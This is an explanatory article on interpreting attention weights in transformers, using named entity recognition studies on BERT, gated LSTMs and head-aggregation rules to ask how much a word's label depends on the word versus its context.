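# Reading word and context contributions from attention weights in multi-head transformers

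## How attention works, and what separating a word from its context means

A transformer is a neural network that represents a text as a sequence of vectors, one for each small piece of text, and updates those vectors over many layers. Most current language models use this design. In each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information between positions in the text, in amounts that depend on numbers called attention weights. Anyone with access to the model can print these weights, and researchers have often tried to use them to explain a model's predictions. One such attempt uses them to estimate how much the label a transformer gives a word depends on the word itself and how much on the words around it.

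### One label, two sources of evidence

The question comes up in named entity recognition, the task of finding the names in a text and classifying what each one refers to. *Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task* (Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder, 2003) set out a version that became a standard test. Every word gets one tag: PER for a person, LOC for a location, ORG for an organization, MISC for other names, and O for a word outside any name. In the paper's example, "U.N. official Ekeus heads for Baghdad", U.N. gets ORG, Ekeus gets PER, Baghdad gets LOC, and the other three words get O.

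*Interpretability Analysis for Named Entity Recognition to Understand System Predictions* (Agarwal, Yang and colleagues, 2020) includes the sentence "Nicholas Romanov abdicated the throne in 1917". The name suggests a person, because Nicholas is a common first name and a capitalized word ending in "-ov" right after it is probably a Slavic surname. A reader who had never seen either name could still tell from the verb, because only people abdicate. Some contexts determine the entity type whatever the name is. In "The flight to X leaves in two hours", X is a location, and in "The CEO of X resigned", it is an organization. Agarwal and colleagues wanted to know whether trained systems rely on the word or its context, but they found no clear way to reduce a transformer's attention weights to one number for each.

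Each tag applies to a single word, so the target word (the word whose label needs explaining) is Romanov, and its context is every other word in the input. Nicholas is therefore part of the context, even though a person would read "Nicholas Romanov" as one name.

### From words to subword tokens

Agarwal and colleagues examined a transformer called BERT. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, gave it a vocabulary of 30,000 entries, far too few to hold every surname. A method called WordPiece therefore splits unlisted words into listed pieces, known as subword tokens. As *Fast WordPiece Tokenization* (Song, Salcianu and colleagues, 2020) describes, WordPiece first splits the text at spaces and punctuation. Within each word, it then takes the longest opening stretch that matches a vocabulary entry and repeats this on whatever remains. A piece that continues a word is marked "##", so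 "johanson" may become "johan" and "##son". If the pieces cannot cover the word, the whole word becomes a single "unknown" token.

According to *Between words and characters* (2021), a history of tokenization methods, WordPiece builds its vocabulary by repeatedly merging the pair of pieces that most improves a simple language model's fit to the data. The resulting pieces may not match the divisions a linguist would make. Rare words are the most likely to be missing from the vocabulary, so the names that matter in this task are often split into several pieces.

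BERT also adds two special tokens that don't represent words, a classification token (CLS) at the front and a separator (SEP) after the sentence. Both take part in attention like any other token. If Romanov splits into "Roman" and "##ov" and the other six words stay whole, the sentence has ten tokens, including CLS and SEP.

Devlin and colleagues label a word by feeding a classifier the final vector of the word's first token, which here is "Roman". The tokens "##ov" and "abdicated" can affect the prediction only through that vector, and attention is the only part of the network that moves information between positions.

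### One attention head, step by step

A head is one attention computation with its own learned matrices. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, defined it as follows. Write $x_i$ for the vector at position $i$. The head multiplies it by three matrices to get a query, a key and a value:

$$q_i = x_i W^Q, \qquad k_i = x_i W^K, \qquad v_i = x_i W^V.$$

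The head then scores every position $j$ against position $i$ by taking the dot product of $i$'s query with $j$'s key. It divides by the square root of $d_k$, the length of these vectors, because dot products of longer vectors tend to be larger and would push the next step to extremes:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}.$$

A function called softmax turns the scores into shares:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}}}.$$

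The number $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for instance, become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The weights that a position gives out always sum to 1, so a higher score for one position lowers the share of all the others, even if nothing about those others has changed. Last, the head uses the weights to average the values:

$$o_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j.$$

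The sum includes $j = i$, since a position also gives weight to itself. The weight from "Roman" to "abdicated" and the weight from "abdicated" to "Roman" are different numbers. The queries and keys alone set the weights, and the values carry the content passed between positions.

In BERT, each position can attend to every position in the input. In the GPT models, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. The vector at "Roman" in a GPT model could therefore contain no information from "abdicated", the best external clue in the sentence, because "abdicated" comes later.

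### Heads, layers and the residual connection

Each layer runs several heads side by side. Vaswani and colleagues argued that a single head has to average different kinds of information into one blend, whereas several heads can each pick up something different. The layer joins the head outputs end to end and multiplies the result by an output matrix $W^O$. As Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, show, one can cut that matrix into a slice $W_O^h$ for each head $h$. The whole attention step at position $i$ then becomes a plain sum:

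$$\mathrm{Attn}_i = \sum_h \sum_j a_{ij}^h \, x_j W_V^h W_O^h.$$

Each head's output passes through that head's own matrices before being added to the total, so a weight of 0.3 scales different vectors in different heads.

The layer does not replace the old vector with this sum. It adds the two and rescales the result, an operation known as layer normalization:

$$y_i = \mathrm{LayerNorm}(x_i + \mathrm{Attn}_i).$$

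The $x_i$ inside the brackets comes from the residual connection, which carries a position's incoming vector around the attention step. This term complicates the split between word and context because attention weights don't measure its contribution. The information already in the vector at "Roman" gets through even if every head at that position gives "Roman" zero weight.

After attention, a small feed-forward network transforms each position's vector separately, with its own residual connection, and the output becomes the next layer's input. The first layer's input vectors come from looking up the token, its position and the sentence it belongs to. From the second layer on, each input vector already holds some information from other positions. This blending is called context mixing, and it builds up through all 24 layers of BERT-large, the larger of the two models Devlin and colleagues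 described.

### What a heat map of attention displays

A heat map of attention shows the $a_{ij}$ for one head as a grid, with the giving positions down the side, the receiving positions along the top, and darker cells for larger weights. *Visualizing Attention in Transformer-Based Language Representation Models* (2019) presents a tool that instead draws lines between tokens, using thickness to show the weight and colour to show the head. A single picture like these covers only a small part of a model. *AttentionViz* (2023) describes a display with a separate small plot for every head, which takes 144 plots even for models smaller than BERT-large.

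People have read plots of attention weights as maps of importance from the start. Vaswani and colleagues suggested that attention might make models easier to interpret, and they printed examples. In one, several heads in the fifth of six layers link the verb "making" to the distant words "more difficult", which complete the phrase. In another, two heads appear to connect "its" with the thing it refers to. These links look like steps in reasoning. The weights also encourage this reading because they are never negative and sum to 1, like shares of credit. The reading is partly justified, since almost nothing passes from $j$ to $i$ in a head where $a_{ij}$ is close to zero. But the weight alone does not establish that $j$ mattered for the label.

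There are also far more attention weights than the two numbers a person wants when asking how much the word counted and how much the context counted. BERT-large has 24 layers of 16 heads, so 384 attention weights link each ordered pair of tokens. The ten-token sentence about Romanov has 100 such pairs, counting each token with itself, and therefore 38,400 weights. In 7,680 of them, the attending token is one of the two that make up "Romanov".

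### Three things "contribution" can mean

"Contribution" can refer to at least three different quantities, so it would help to know what the two numbers should measure before reducing 7,680 weights to them.

One is what each source could do by itself: would the model still predict "person" from the word alone, or from the context alone? Another is what the model loses when one source goes missing. Researchers call the second kind of test ablation: they remove or mask part of the input and measure the change in the output. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations that pick out pieces of the input, gave formulas for both. Let $m(x)$ be the probability that the model assigns to its predicted label on the full input $x$, and let $r$ be the selected part. Then

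$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r),$$

where $x \setminus r$ is the input without $r$. The first name is a little confusing, since a low score means that the part suffices.

When the input has only two parts, a word $w$ and its context $c$, removing the word leaves the context. The loss from removing the word, $m(x) - m(c)$, is therefore also the amount by which the context alone falls short of the full input. The two meanings can still give opposite impressions. Suppose (the figures are invented) that the model gives "person" a probability of 0.98 on the full Romanov sentence, 0.95 on the word alone and 0.94 on the context alone. Each source contributes nearly everything when judged by what it can do alone, but the word contributes only 0.04 and the context only 0.03 when judged by removal, because their evidence is redundant.

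In "The flight to Washington leaves in two hours", by contrast, the context contributes more than the word by both measures. Washington can be a person, a state or a city, so the word alone might give "location" a probability of only 0.50, against 0.96 for the context alone and 0.97 for the two together. Removing the context then lowers the probability by 0.47, while removing the word lowers it by 0.01.

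Two shares that must sum to 1 describe the second sentence well enough but the first one badly. An even split would fit Romanov, but it would equally fit a sentence in which word and context are each useless alone and decisive together. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) point out in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that reading a heat map as an explanation assumes that the parts of an input contribute independently of one another. Redundant evidence, which is common in ordinary sentences, breaks that assumption.

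The remaining meaning concerns how much of the network's final vector at "Roman" comes from the word's own tokens and how much comes from other positions. Attention weights bear most directly on this meaning because they control how information from different positions is mixed. But the vector may hold a good deal about the sentence that the label classifier ignores, such as its tense or the object of its verb, so the vector could come mostly from context even when the label depends almost entirely on the name.

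### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. A heat map for the Romanov sentence could be plausible without being faithful. If "abdicated" is the darkest cell, anyone who knows what abdicating involves will find the map convincing, but the model may have only recognized a surname, in which case it would have answered "person" in any sentence. Plausible but unfaithful explanations worry Jacovi and Goldberg most. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They also argue that human approval cannot test faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model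 and not need the explanation.

DeYoung and colleagues measured separately how well attention weights match human explanations and how well they identify the words a prediction depends on. Their models had a single attention layer on top, with one weight per token, so there were no heads to combine. They compared the attention weights with two other ways of scoring tokens: gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in each token's vector, and LIME, which fits a simple model to the original model's outputs on altered inputs. On five of the seven datasets, attention agreed best with the evidence that human annotators had marked. On all seven, removing the tokens that attention ranked highest lowered the model's confidence less than removing the top tokens from either of the other methods. For movie reviews, the average drop was 0.129 with attention, 0.142 with gradients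 and 0.187 with LIME. Ranking tokens at random gave a drop of 0.058, so on that dataset the attention weights did carry some information about what the model used. Researchers have long disputed how much attention's weaker results on this second measure should count against it.

Removal tests are only a proxy for faithfulness. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) points out that cutting words may leave a text unlike anything the model normally handles, and treats measuring faithfulness as an open problem because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation simpler than the model will be perfectly faithful. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for a given task and inputs, and whether that is enough for the intended use.

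## The named entity study that met the problem

Agarwal and colleagues first built systems that receive only a word or only its context, and measured how well each one tags names. They also built a network with one adjustable number for the word and another for its context, and looked for a similar pair of numbers in BERT. The restricted systems' scores measure behaviour directly, so they can be used to check the internal numbers in both cases.

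### Systems that receive part of the sentence

The simplest word-only system is a lookup table. It gives each word its most frequent tag in the training data, and it gives O to any word that isn't there. Another word-only system is a logistic regression on the word's GloVe vector, a list of 300 numbers learned from how the word occurs across a very large collection of web text. Words with similar uses have similar GloVe vectors, so this system can tag a new name if it is used like names in the training data.

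To represent the context, Agarwal and colleagues used an LSTM, an older type of network that processes a sentence one word at a time and keeps a running summary called the hidden state. In the Romanov sentence, the hidden state after "Nicholas" summarizes everything before the target word. A second LSTM runs backwards from the end of the sentence, and its hidden state after "abdicated" summarizes everything after the target word. The two hidden states are joined end to end to represent the context, and neither includes the target word. The full LSTM system uses hidden states that do include it.

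Most of these systems end in a conditional random field (CRF), a layer that chooses all the tags in a sentence jointly. The tag of one word can then affect the tag of its neighbour, so a CRF adds a little context to a system that otherwise works from single words.

BERT is harder to divide, since its layers mix word and context from the start. Agarwal and colleagues tried to project its vectors into a word part and a context part, by training the projections to predict the word itself and the words around it, but this did not work well. They compared three versions of BERT-large instead:

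- Full BERT, which they fine-tuned (trained further for this task) on whole sentences.
- Word-only BERT, a separate model that they fine-tuned on single words, keeping the frequency with which each word had each tag.
- Context-only BERT, which is full BERT again with no new training. At test time they replaced one word at a time with a placeholder, a spare vocabulary entry with no associations to any entity type.

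An earlier version of the paper had no word-only BERT, because a single word did not seem like a meaningful input for a model built on attention.

### How well each source does alone

The table below gives F1 scores, counted word by word. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the system's entity tags that are right) and recall (the share of true entity words that it tags correctly). The Wikipedia column gives scores for systems trained on CoNLL news text. MUC-6 is an older news benchmark with its own training data.

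| System | CoNLL | Wikipedia | MUC-6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 67.7 | 39.8 | 65.2 |
| Word only, GloVe and logistic regression | 77.2 | 53.4 | 73.4 |
| Word, GloVe fine-tuned, with CRF | 79.0 | 53.1 | 79.5 |
| Context before the word, LSTM | 50.8 | 28.4 | 64.7 |
| Context after the word, LSTM | 56.6 | 29.6 | 59.2 |
| Context on both sides, LSTM | 59.8 | 30.2 | 61.1 |
| Full LSTM | 91.0 | 63.6 | 90.9 |
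| Word-only BERT | 80.3 | 58.0 | 76.5 |
| Context-only BERT | 51.6 | 52.2 | 73.5 |
| Full BERT | 92.5 | 75.2 | 96.7 |

The word alone does better than the context alone in every like-for-like comparison, and Agarwal and colleagues conclude that systems mostly learn the names. But the gap varies widely. Word-only BERT leads context-only BERT by 28.7 points on CoNLL, 5.8 on Wikipedia and 3.0 on MUC-6. They attribute the large CoNLL gap to the overlap between training and test names. About 65% of the entity words in the CoNLL test set also occur in its training set, against 42% for the Wikipedia text. The lower overlap fits the fall in word-only BERT's score on Wikipedia, but overlap can't explain the narrow gap on MUC-6, where it is 64%. A more likely reason there is that an honorific such as "Mr." precedes 35% of the person names in the test set, which makes the context unusually informative.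 CoNLL also has its own conventions, with 32% of its organizations occurring in sports results such as "France 0 Italy 1".

The two BERT scores also measure different things. The 80.3 shows what a model can achieve when trained only on single words. The 51.6 shows how well a model trained on whole sentences handles a placeholder it never saw in fine-tuning, and a model trained for that situation might do better. Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues (2021) tested a similar idea in *Context-aware Adversarial Training for Name Regularity Bias in Named Entity Recognition*. They collected 5,275 Wikipedia sentences in which the name suggests one type and the nearby words suggest another, such as a sentence about Obama, a city in Japan. BERT-large, fine-tuned on CoNLL, scored 75.6 on these sentences. After they added training examples with the name masked, it scored 82.9, and its score on the ordinary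 CoNLL test barely changed.

Much of the CoNLL gap has little to do with telling people from places. Agarwal and colleagues also scored the systems on whether they recognized a word as part of a name at all, whatever type they gave it. Word-only BERT reached 95.1 and context-only BERT 60.1. A capital letter gives away a good deal here, and the placeholder hides it. Dividing the ordinary recall by the recall on this easier test gives the share of recognized entity words that also got the right type:

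| | Word-only BERT | Context-only BERT |
|---|---|---|
| CoNLL | 84% | 86% |
| Wikipedia | 66% | 83% |
| MUC-6 | 84% | 97% |

The comparison may overstate how much the context helps, because the two models recognize different words and context-only BERT may recognize the easier ones. Even so, the conclusion that the word matters more applies to the whole tagging task. By these figures, the context is at least as useful as the word for the narrower task of choosing among entity types, which is where "abdicated" helps in the Romanov sentence.

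Agarwal and colleagues also found that BERT does not always use context better than an LSTM. On CoNLL, context-only BERT scored 51.6 and the context-only LSTM scored 59.8. The comparison is a little unfair to BERT, since only the LSTM was trained without the target word. But when Ghaddar and colleagues left the misleading names in place, fine-tuned BERT models scored about 75, while three LSTM-based systems trained on the same data scored between 28 and 38.

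Newer models have raised the CoNLL score only slightly. In *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition*, Zhan, Wang and Huang (2026) fine-tuned eight open large language models and got scores of up to 93.9, compared with 91.7 for a BERT tagger. Both scores are counted by whole names, so they aren't exactly comparable with those above. To test whether such models merely remember which label goes with which name, they replaced labels such as LOC with arbitrary letters, and average F1 changed by less than 0.2 points. They conclude that the models recognize entities and do not rely on memorized pairs. But the swap leaves the names and sentences unchanged, so a model that ignored context could pass by learning what each letter stands for. Their error analysis is more relevant to the split between word and context. Llama 3.1 8B's most common error was choosing the wrong type, as when it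 tagged "Permian" in "Permian cash prices" as a location. Zhan and colleagues attribute such errors to what the model learned about the word before fine-tuning.

### How much the context could give

A low context-only score can mean that the system missed the clues or that the sentence contained none. To tell these apart, Agarwal and colleagues took 200 words that the context-only LSTM had tagged wrongly, blanked them out, and asked three people to choose the type from the rest of the sentence. The annotators could pick several options, and the option with the most votes counted as their answer.

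The majority of annotators chose the correct label in 47 of the 200 cases (23.5%) and a wrong label in 55.5%. In the other 21% there was no majority. One sentence described a brawl between students and restaurant owners in ____. The annotators, the LSTM and BERT all labeled the blank as a location, but the missing word was "October". On a control set of 20 words that the LSTM had tagged correctly, the annotators were right 85% of the time, so they understood the task.

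Given the same 200 words without their sentences, people did much better, with 132 correct. Some of their mistakes came from the conventions of the data. For example, CoNLL often labels Philadelphia as an organization because the name refers to the sports team in its articles, but someone who sees only the word will call it a location. The sample is biased towards the word because Agarwal and colleagues chose it from cases where a context-only system had already failed.

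Context-only BERT correctly classified 65.9% of the cases that people solved from context and 49.3% of those that they did not. It may have picked up regularities in the training text that a human reader would not think of as evidence. So the amount of information a context provides depends on who or what is using it. Agarwal (2023), in *Practical Named Entity Recognition*, a doctoral thesis that continued this work, focused on constraining contexts, which strongly indicate one entity type. Agarwal argues that a system should get the type right in such a context whatever the name is, and that the share of sentences with such contexts limits how much this ability can help.

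### What an ideal combination would recover

Agarwal and colleagues then ran oracle experiments, in which a hypothetical judge with the correct answers picks whichever system is right for each word. The oracle scored 75.3 on CoNLL with the forward and backward context-only LSTMs, while a single network given both contexts scored 59.8. Pairing the context-only LSTM with context-only BERT gave 83.7, far above either alone. The oracle scores are upper limits, and some of the gain is luck, because two systems choosing among five tags will sometimes be right where the other is wrong even if neither system's output indicates when it is reliable.

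An oracle choosing between word-only and context-only BERT scored 92.5 on CoNLL, the same as full BERT, and 86.8 on Wikipedia, where full BERT scored 75.2. Agarwal and colleagues write that the oracle also improves on full BERT on MUC-6, but their table lists 93.7 for the oracle and 96.7 for full BERT. If the table is right, full BERT probably tagged some words correctly by combining evidence from the word and its context when neither was enough alone. Splitting the credit into a word share and a context share cannot capture the effect of that combination.

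When the oracle could also choose full BERT, it reached 96.5 on CoNLL, 90.1 on Wikipedia and 98.5 on MUC-6. The matching CoNLL scores therefore come from different errors. BERT sometimes tagged a word correctly when it was hidden but incorrectly when it was visible, which suggests that the visible word outweighed useful context.

### A network with one number for each source

Restricted systems show what each source can do without the other. To see what a network favours when it has both, Agarwal and colleagues added gates, learned numbers between 0 and 1 that scale a vector up or down, to the LSTM system. Write $x_i$ for the GloVe vector of word $i$. The network first makes a word vector and a context vector:

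$$x_i^w = W^w x_i, \qquad x_i^c = \left[h^{\text{fw}}_{i-1};\; h^{\text{bw}}_{i+1}\right].$$

Here $h^{\text{fw}}_{i-1}$ is the forward LSTM's hidden state at the previous word, $h^{\text{bw}}_{i+1}$ is the backward LSTM's at the next word, and the semicolon joins them end to end. The network computes each gate from both vectors, using a function $\sigma$ that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1:

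$$g_i^w = \sigma\left(W^{gw}\left[x_i^w; x_i^c\right]\right), \qquad g_i^c = \sigma\left(W^{gc}\left[x_i^w; x_i^c\right]\right).$$

It then adds the two scaled vectors:

$$x_i^{wc} = g_i^w x_i^w + g_i^c x_i^c.$$

A linear layer converts the result into a score for each tag, and a CRF chooses the final tags. Every word in the test set therefore comes with one number for itself and one for its context. The averages on CoNLL were:

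| | Context gate | Word gate |
|---|---|---|
| Entity, tagged correctly | 0.906 | 0.831 |
| Entity, tagged wrongly | 0.906 | 0.651 |
| Non-entity, tagged correctly | 0.613 | 0.897 |
| Non-entity, tagged wrongly | 0.900 | 0.613 |

For entities, the context gate is the same whether the network is right or wrong, but the word gate is much lower when the network is wrong. Agarwal and colleagues take this as a sign that the network relies too heavily on the word's identity.

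Their interpretation is based on how the gate values change. For entities, the context gate is higher than the word gate even when the prediction is correct, so treating the values themselves as importance scores would lead to the opposite conclusion, that context matters more. Yet the word-based systems beat the context-only ones by about 20 points on CoNLL.

### Why a gate is not a clean importance value

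The two gates don't have to sum to 1. Their averages sum to 1.737 for correctly tagged entities and 1.557 for wrongly tagged ones. The context gate makes up 52% of the first sum and 58% of the second, even though its average is the same for both.

A gate also multiplies a vector whose size it does not reveal. Because the next layer is linear, the score for a tag $t$ splits exactly into two parts, apart from any constant:

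$$u_t \cdot x_i^{wc} = g_i^w\,(u_t \cdot x_i^w) + g_i^c\,(u_t \cdot x_i^c),$$

where $u_t$ is that layer's vector of weights for the tag. Suppose, with invented figures, that $u_t \cdot x_i^w$ is 4 and $u_t \cdot x_i^c$ is 1. With the average gates for a correct entity, the word adds 3.32 to the score and the context adds 0.91, even though the context has the larger gate. If $u_t \cdot x_i^c$ were negative, a larger context gate would count against the tag. The products would be a better measure of contribution than the gates, and this network makes them easy to compute, but Agarwal and colleagues report only the gates.

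Training does not determine a gate's level either. A gate of 0.8 on one vector has the same effect as a gate of 0.4 on a vector twice as long, and the network can learn either. Each gate also depends on both the word and the context, so the word gate at "Romanov" could fall if "abdicated" were changed to another verb, even with the name unchanged.

The drop in the word gate on errors has more than one possible cause. In *Gating Mechanisms for Combining Character and Word-level Word Representations* (2019), a gate mixed a vector for the whole word with a vector built from its letters. The gate gave more weight to the letter-based vector when the word was rare, presumably because rare words have poorer vectors. Named entity systems make more mistakes on names missing from their training data, so the lower word gate on errors could partly reflect unfamiliar names. The gate would then be giving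 less weight to a word vector that carries little information, and the lack of information would cause the mistake. This is hard to reconcile with over-reliance on the word, which one would expect to produce mistakes when the word gate is high.

Deshmukh, Brenner and colleagues directly tested gates as importance scores, using simulated brain recordings rather than text. In *Gate-Based Feature Importance in Simulation-Based Inference for EEG* (2026), they trained a network to infer four properties of a simulated patch of brain from seven features of its electrical signal, with a learned gate on each feature. They then removed each feature in turn and retrained the network from scratch. Removing total signal power did about five times as much damage as removing any other feature, but it ranked last or second to last according to the gates. They also computed an importance score for each feature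 by multiplying its gate by the feature's size. Across all seven features, the rank correlation between this score and the damage from removal was −0.61 when the gates were independent and −0.56 when they had to sum to 1. With the gates alone, the correlations were weaker but still negative.

The networks with independent gates predicted as well as those without gates, so poor training does not explain the mismatch. Deshmukh and colleagues recommend checking learned weights against a causal test before reporting them as importance. Agarwal and colleagues had such tests, in effect, in their restricted systems. The scores of those systems are the main evidence for their claim that the word is important, and the gates add little further support.

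### The attempt on BERT

The gated network produced one number for the word and one for its context. BERT doesn't, so Agarwal and colleagues tried to derive these two numbers from its many attention weights.

The reduction had two steps. First they took the maximum over all heads for each subword token, and then the maximum over the tokens of the word and over the tokens of the context. If position $i$ gives out the weights, $W$ is the set of tokens in the target word and $C$ is the set of tokens in the context, the calculation is

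$$A_j = \max_h a_{ij}^h, \qquad S_{\text{word}} = \max_{j \in W} A_j, \qquad S_{\text{context}} = \max_{j \in C} A_j.$$

They also tried the mean in place of the maximum and reported, in half a sentence, similar final values "for both in all cases".

"Both" most naturally means the word and the context, which the sentence mentions last. It could conceivably mean the maximum and the mean, but those are close only if the weights are nearly equal, which would be a striking finding in itself. "All cases" is vaguer and might refer to the choice between maximum and mean, to correct and incorrect predictions, or to every sentence in the study.

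The paper gives no figures, so a reader can't tell how similar the values were or how much they varied between sentences. It also doesn't identify the layer or the position whose outgoing weights it used (the $i$ in the formula, which supplies the query). With "Roman" as that position, the Romanov sentence yields 160 weights in one layer and 3,840 across all 24. The paper doesn't specify whether the special tokens counted as context.

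The missing layer matters a great deal. Ghaddar and colleagues counted, in each layer of a BERT-large model fine-tuned on CoNLL, how many of the 16 heads put their largest weight on the name being labelled. Only a few did in the lowest layers, but almost all did in the last two. Two people could therefore correctly report opposite results, with attention going mostly to the context in layer 2 and mostly to the name in layer 24.

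So the similar values are weak evidence that BERT uses word and context equally. They might reflect the model, the choice of layer, or how the weights were combined, since taking a maximum or a mean over many weights can hide a real difference.

### A hypothesis that points the other way

Later in the same article, Agarwal and colleagues suggest that attention to the current word probably dominates BERT's output vector, so that the relevant context words contribute little. They use this to explain the oracle result in which hiding a word sometimes corrected its tag. They reason that the model would give little attention to a placeholder in the word's position, so the context could contribute more. In an earlier version, they also said that softmax made the dominance worse, but they removed this remark from the published article.

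This is hard to reconcile with their own attempt at measurement, which found similar values for the word and the context. If attention to the word is much larger than attention to everything else, some reasonable summary of the weights ought to show it. The average makes the conflict sharper. If the mean weight were equal for word and context in the Romanov sentence, with the special tokens counted as context, the word would receive only 20% of the attention, because it has two of the ten tokens.

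Both statements could be true if they concern different layers, or if the reduction hid the word's dominance. Agarwal and colleagues do not discuss the conflict, and they present the word's dominance as a hypothesis. Testing it would require comparing the weights given to the target position before and after masking, a comparison they do not report.

The layer counts from Ghaddar and colleagues give the hypothesis some support, at least for the top of the network, where nearly every head favoured the name. Agarwal and colleagues had proposed weakening the word's influence in some training examples. Ghaddar and colleagues tried a similar remedy, adding learned noise to the vectors of names so that the model could rely on them less. This raised the score on misleading names from 75.6 to 86.1, and combining the noise with masking and with freezing the lower half of the network raised it to 89.7.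 In both retrained models, fewer heads in the top layers pointed to the name.

In the study by Ghaddar and colleagues, attention and behaviour moved in the same direction, which the reduction to two numbers had not shown. But they compared differently trained models on the same sentences, and they counted heads without merging their weights. A head that gives the name a weight of 0.30 and every other token slightly less therefore adds as much to their count as a head that gives the name 0.95.

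## Combining many heads into one value

An aggregation rule is any operation that turns many attention weights into one value. The weights don't determine how much each head should count, so anyone who wants one value per token has to decide. Ghaddar and colleagues treated every head equally when they counted the heads that put their largest weight on the name. Agarwal and colleagues tried two aggregation rules, the maximum and the mean. These can disagree because a single large weight is enough to make the maximum high, while the mean depends on all the weights.

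### Why heads are hard to pool

Softmax runs separately in each head, so each head's weights sum to 1 however well or badly the tokens match its query. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score in a head leaves its weights unchanged. A weight of 0.6 can therefore mark a strong match or just the best of several poor ones, and pooling weights across heads treats both cases alike.

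Heads also have different functions. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, a review by Kadem and Zheng (2026), describes two kinds of heads that Clark and colleagues found in 2019. Some link verbs to their direct objects ("baked" to "cake"), and others link pronouns to the people they refer to ("her" to "lawyer"). Averaging the attention weights of one head of each kind gives values that describe neither relation.

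More recent work tests these jobs by changing the weights. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (Maka, Semerci and colleagues, 2026) uses sentences in which the correct translation of a word depends on an earlier word. For instance, the German for "it" depends on the gender of the noun that "it" refers to. Maka and colleagues made one head at a time give 99% of its weight to the word that determines the choice, and measured how often the model preferred the correct translation. In the EuroLLM 1.7B model, changing a single head this way raised accuracy by 3 percentage points from a baseline of 83.1%. The same head also helped when they moved its weight to other words, in other languages and for other kinds of ambiguity, so one head can serve several relations.

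Many heads can also be removed with little effect on performance. As Kadem and Zheng recount, Michel and colleagues (2019) set the output of each of BERT-base's 144 heads (12 layers of 12) to zero and found that most contributed little. In the same year, Voita and colleagues gave each head a learned on-off switch and penalized the model for using more heads. Both groups could remove most heads without a collapse in performance.

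A head can do useful work even if removing it changes little, because another head may do the same job. Removing both may then do serious damage. Maka and colleagues suspect this kind of redundancy in EuroLLM, where one head gave a lot of weight to a relevant word, yet cutting that weight to almost nothing did not significantly lower accuracy. A nearby head attends to a similar relation and may have compensated. In such a case, the large weight correctly shows where the head attended, but the prediction did not depend on it.

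### Five aggregation rules and a small example

The example below uses a shortened sentence, "Romanov abdicated the throne", and invented weights for three heads in one layer. All the weights are for attention from "Roman" to each token. The last three columns combine the heads by taking the mean, maximum and product for each token, with the product multiplied by 100,000 to make it readable.

| Token | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | Mean | Maximum | Product (× 100,000) |
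|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLS | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.040 | 0.05 | 5 |
| Roman | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.190 | 0.50 | 50 |
| ##ov | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.157 | 0.40 | 40 |
| abdicated | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.220 | 0.60 | 54 |
| the | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.027 | 0.05 | 1 |
| throne | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.060 | 0.15 | 3 |
| SEP | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.307 | 0.85 | 85 |

Head 1 attends mostly to the name, head 2 to the verb and its object, and head 3 to the separator. Write $a_j^h$ for the weight that "Roman" gives to token $j$ in head $h$, and $H$ for the number of heads. The rules in the table are

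$$\text{mean}_j = \frac{1}{H}\sum_h a_j^h, \qquad \text{max}_j = \max_h a_j^h, \qquad \text{product}_j = \prod_h a_j^h.$$

**The mean** is higher for tokens that receive weight from many heads. Its values still sum to 1, which makes them look like shares of credit, and the sum over heads ranks tokens in the same order. But the mean depends heavily on how many heads share each attention pattern. If a layer of 16 heads had one like head 1, one like head 2 and fourteen like head 3, the mean for "Roman" would drop from 0.190 to 0.052 and the mean for "abdicated" from 0.220 to 0.066, while the separator would get 0.748, even though the two heads that attend to the sentence would be unchanged.

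**The maximum** is the largest weight a token gets from any one head. It would be the same in the 16-head layer. A token that got 0.25 from every head would have a higher mean than "abdicated", but its maximum would be less than half as large. The maxima in the table sum to 2.60 rather than 1, so they aren't shares of a whole, and adding heads can raise them but never lower them.

This may help explain the similar values that Agarwal and colleagues reported for word and context. The maximum in this example is 0.50 for "Roman" and 0.60 for "abdicated", although heads 1 and 2 treat them in opposite ways. With 16 heads in a layer, there is a good chance that at least one attends strongly to the name and another to a nearby word. Both maxima will then be high, which shows only that the layer has a head of each kind. The means are also close in this example, at 0.19 and 0.22, because the two heads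 cancel out.

**The product** favors tokens that get some weight from every head, since one tiny weight makes the whole product small. If head 3 gave "abdicated" 0.003 instead of 0.03, the product would fall to a tenth of its value, while the mean would fall only from 0.220 to 0.211. This makes the product a poor fit for heads that specialize. A head that attends to pronouns gives verbs almost no weight, which makes a verb's product small even when another head gives it a large weight.

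**Selection** keeps some heads and discards the others. The result depends on the selection criterion, since head 1 gives almost all the weight to the name and head 2 gives almost all of it to the verb. *RCStat* (2025), for example, describes a method for tracing a generated passage back to parts of the prompt that scores all the heads in the model and uses only the highest-scoring ones.

**Learned weighting** gives each head a coefficient $\theta_h$ and adds up the results:

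$$\text{score}_j = \sum_h \theta_h\, a_j^h.$$

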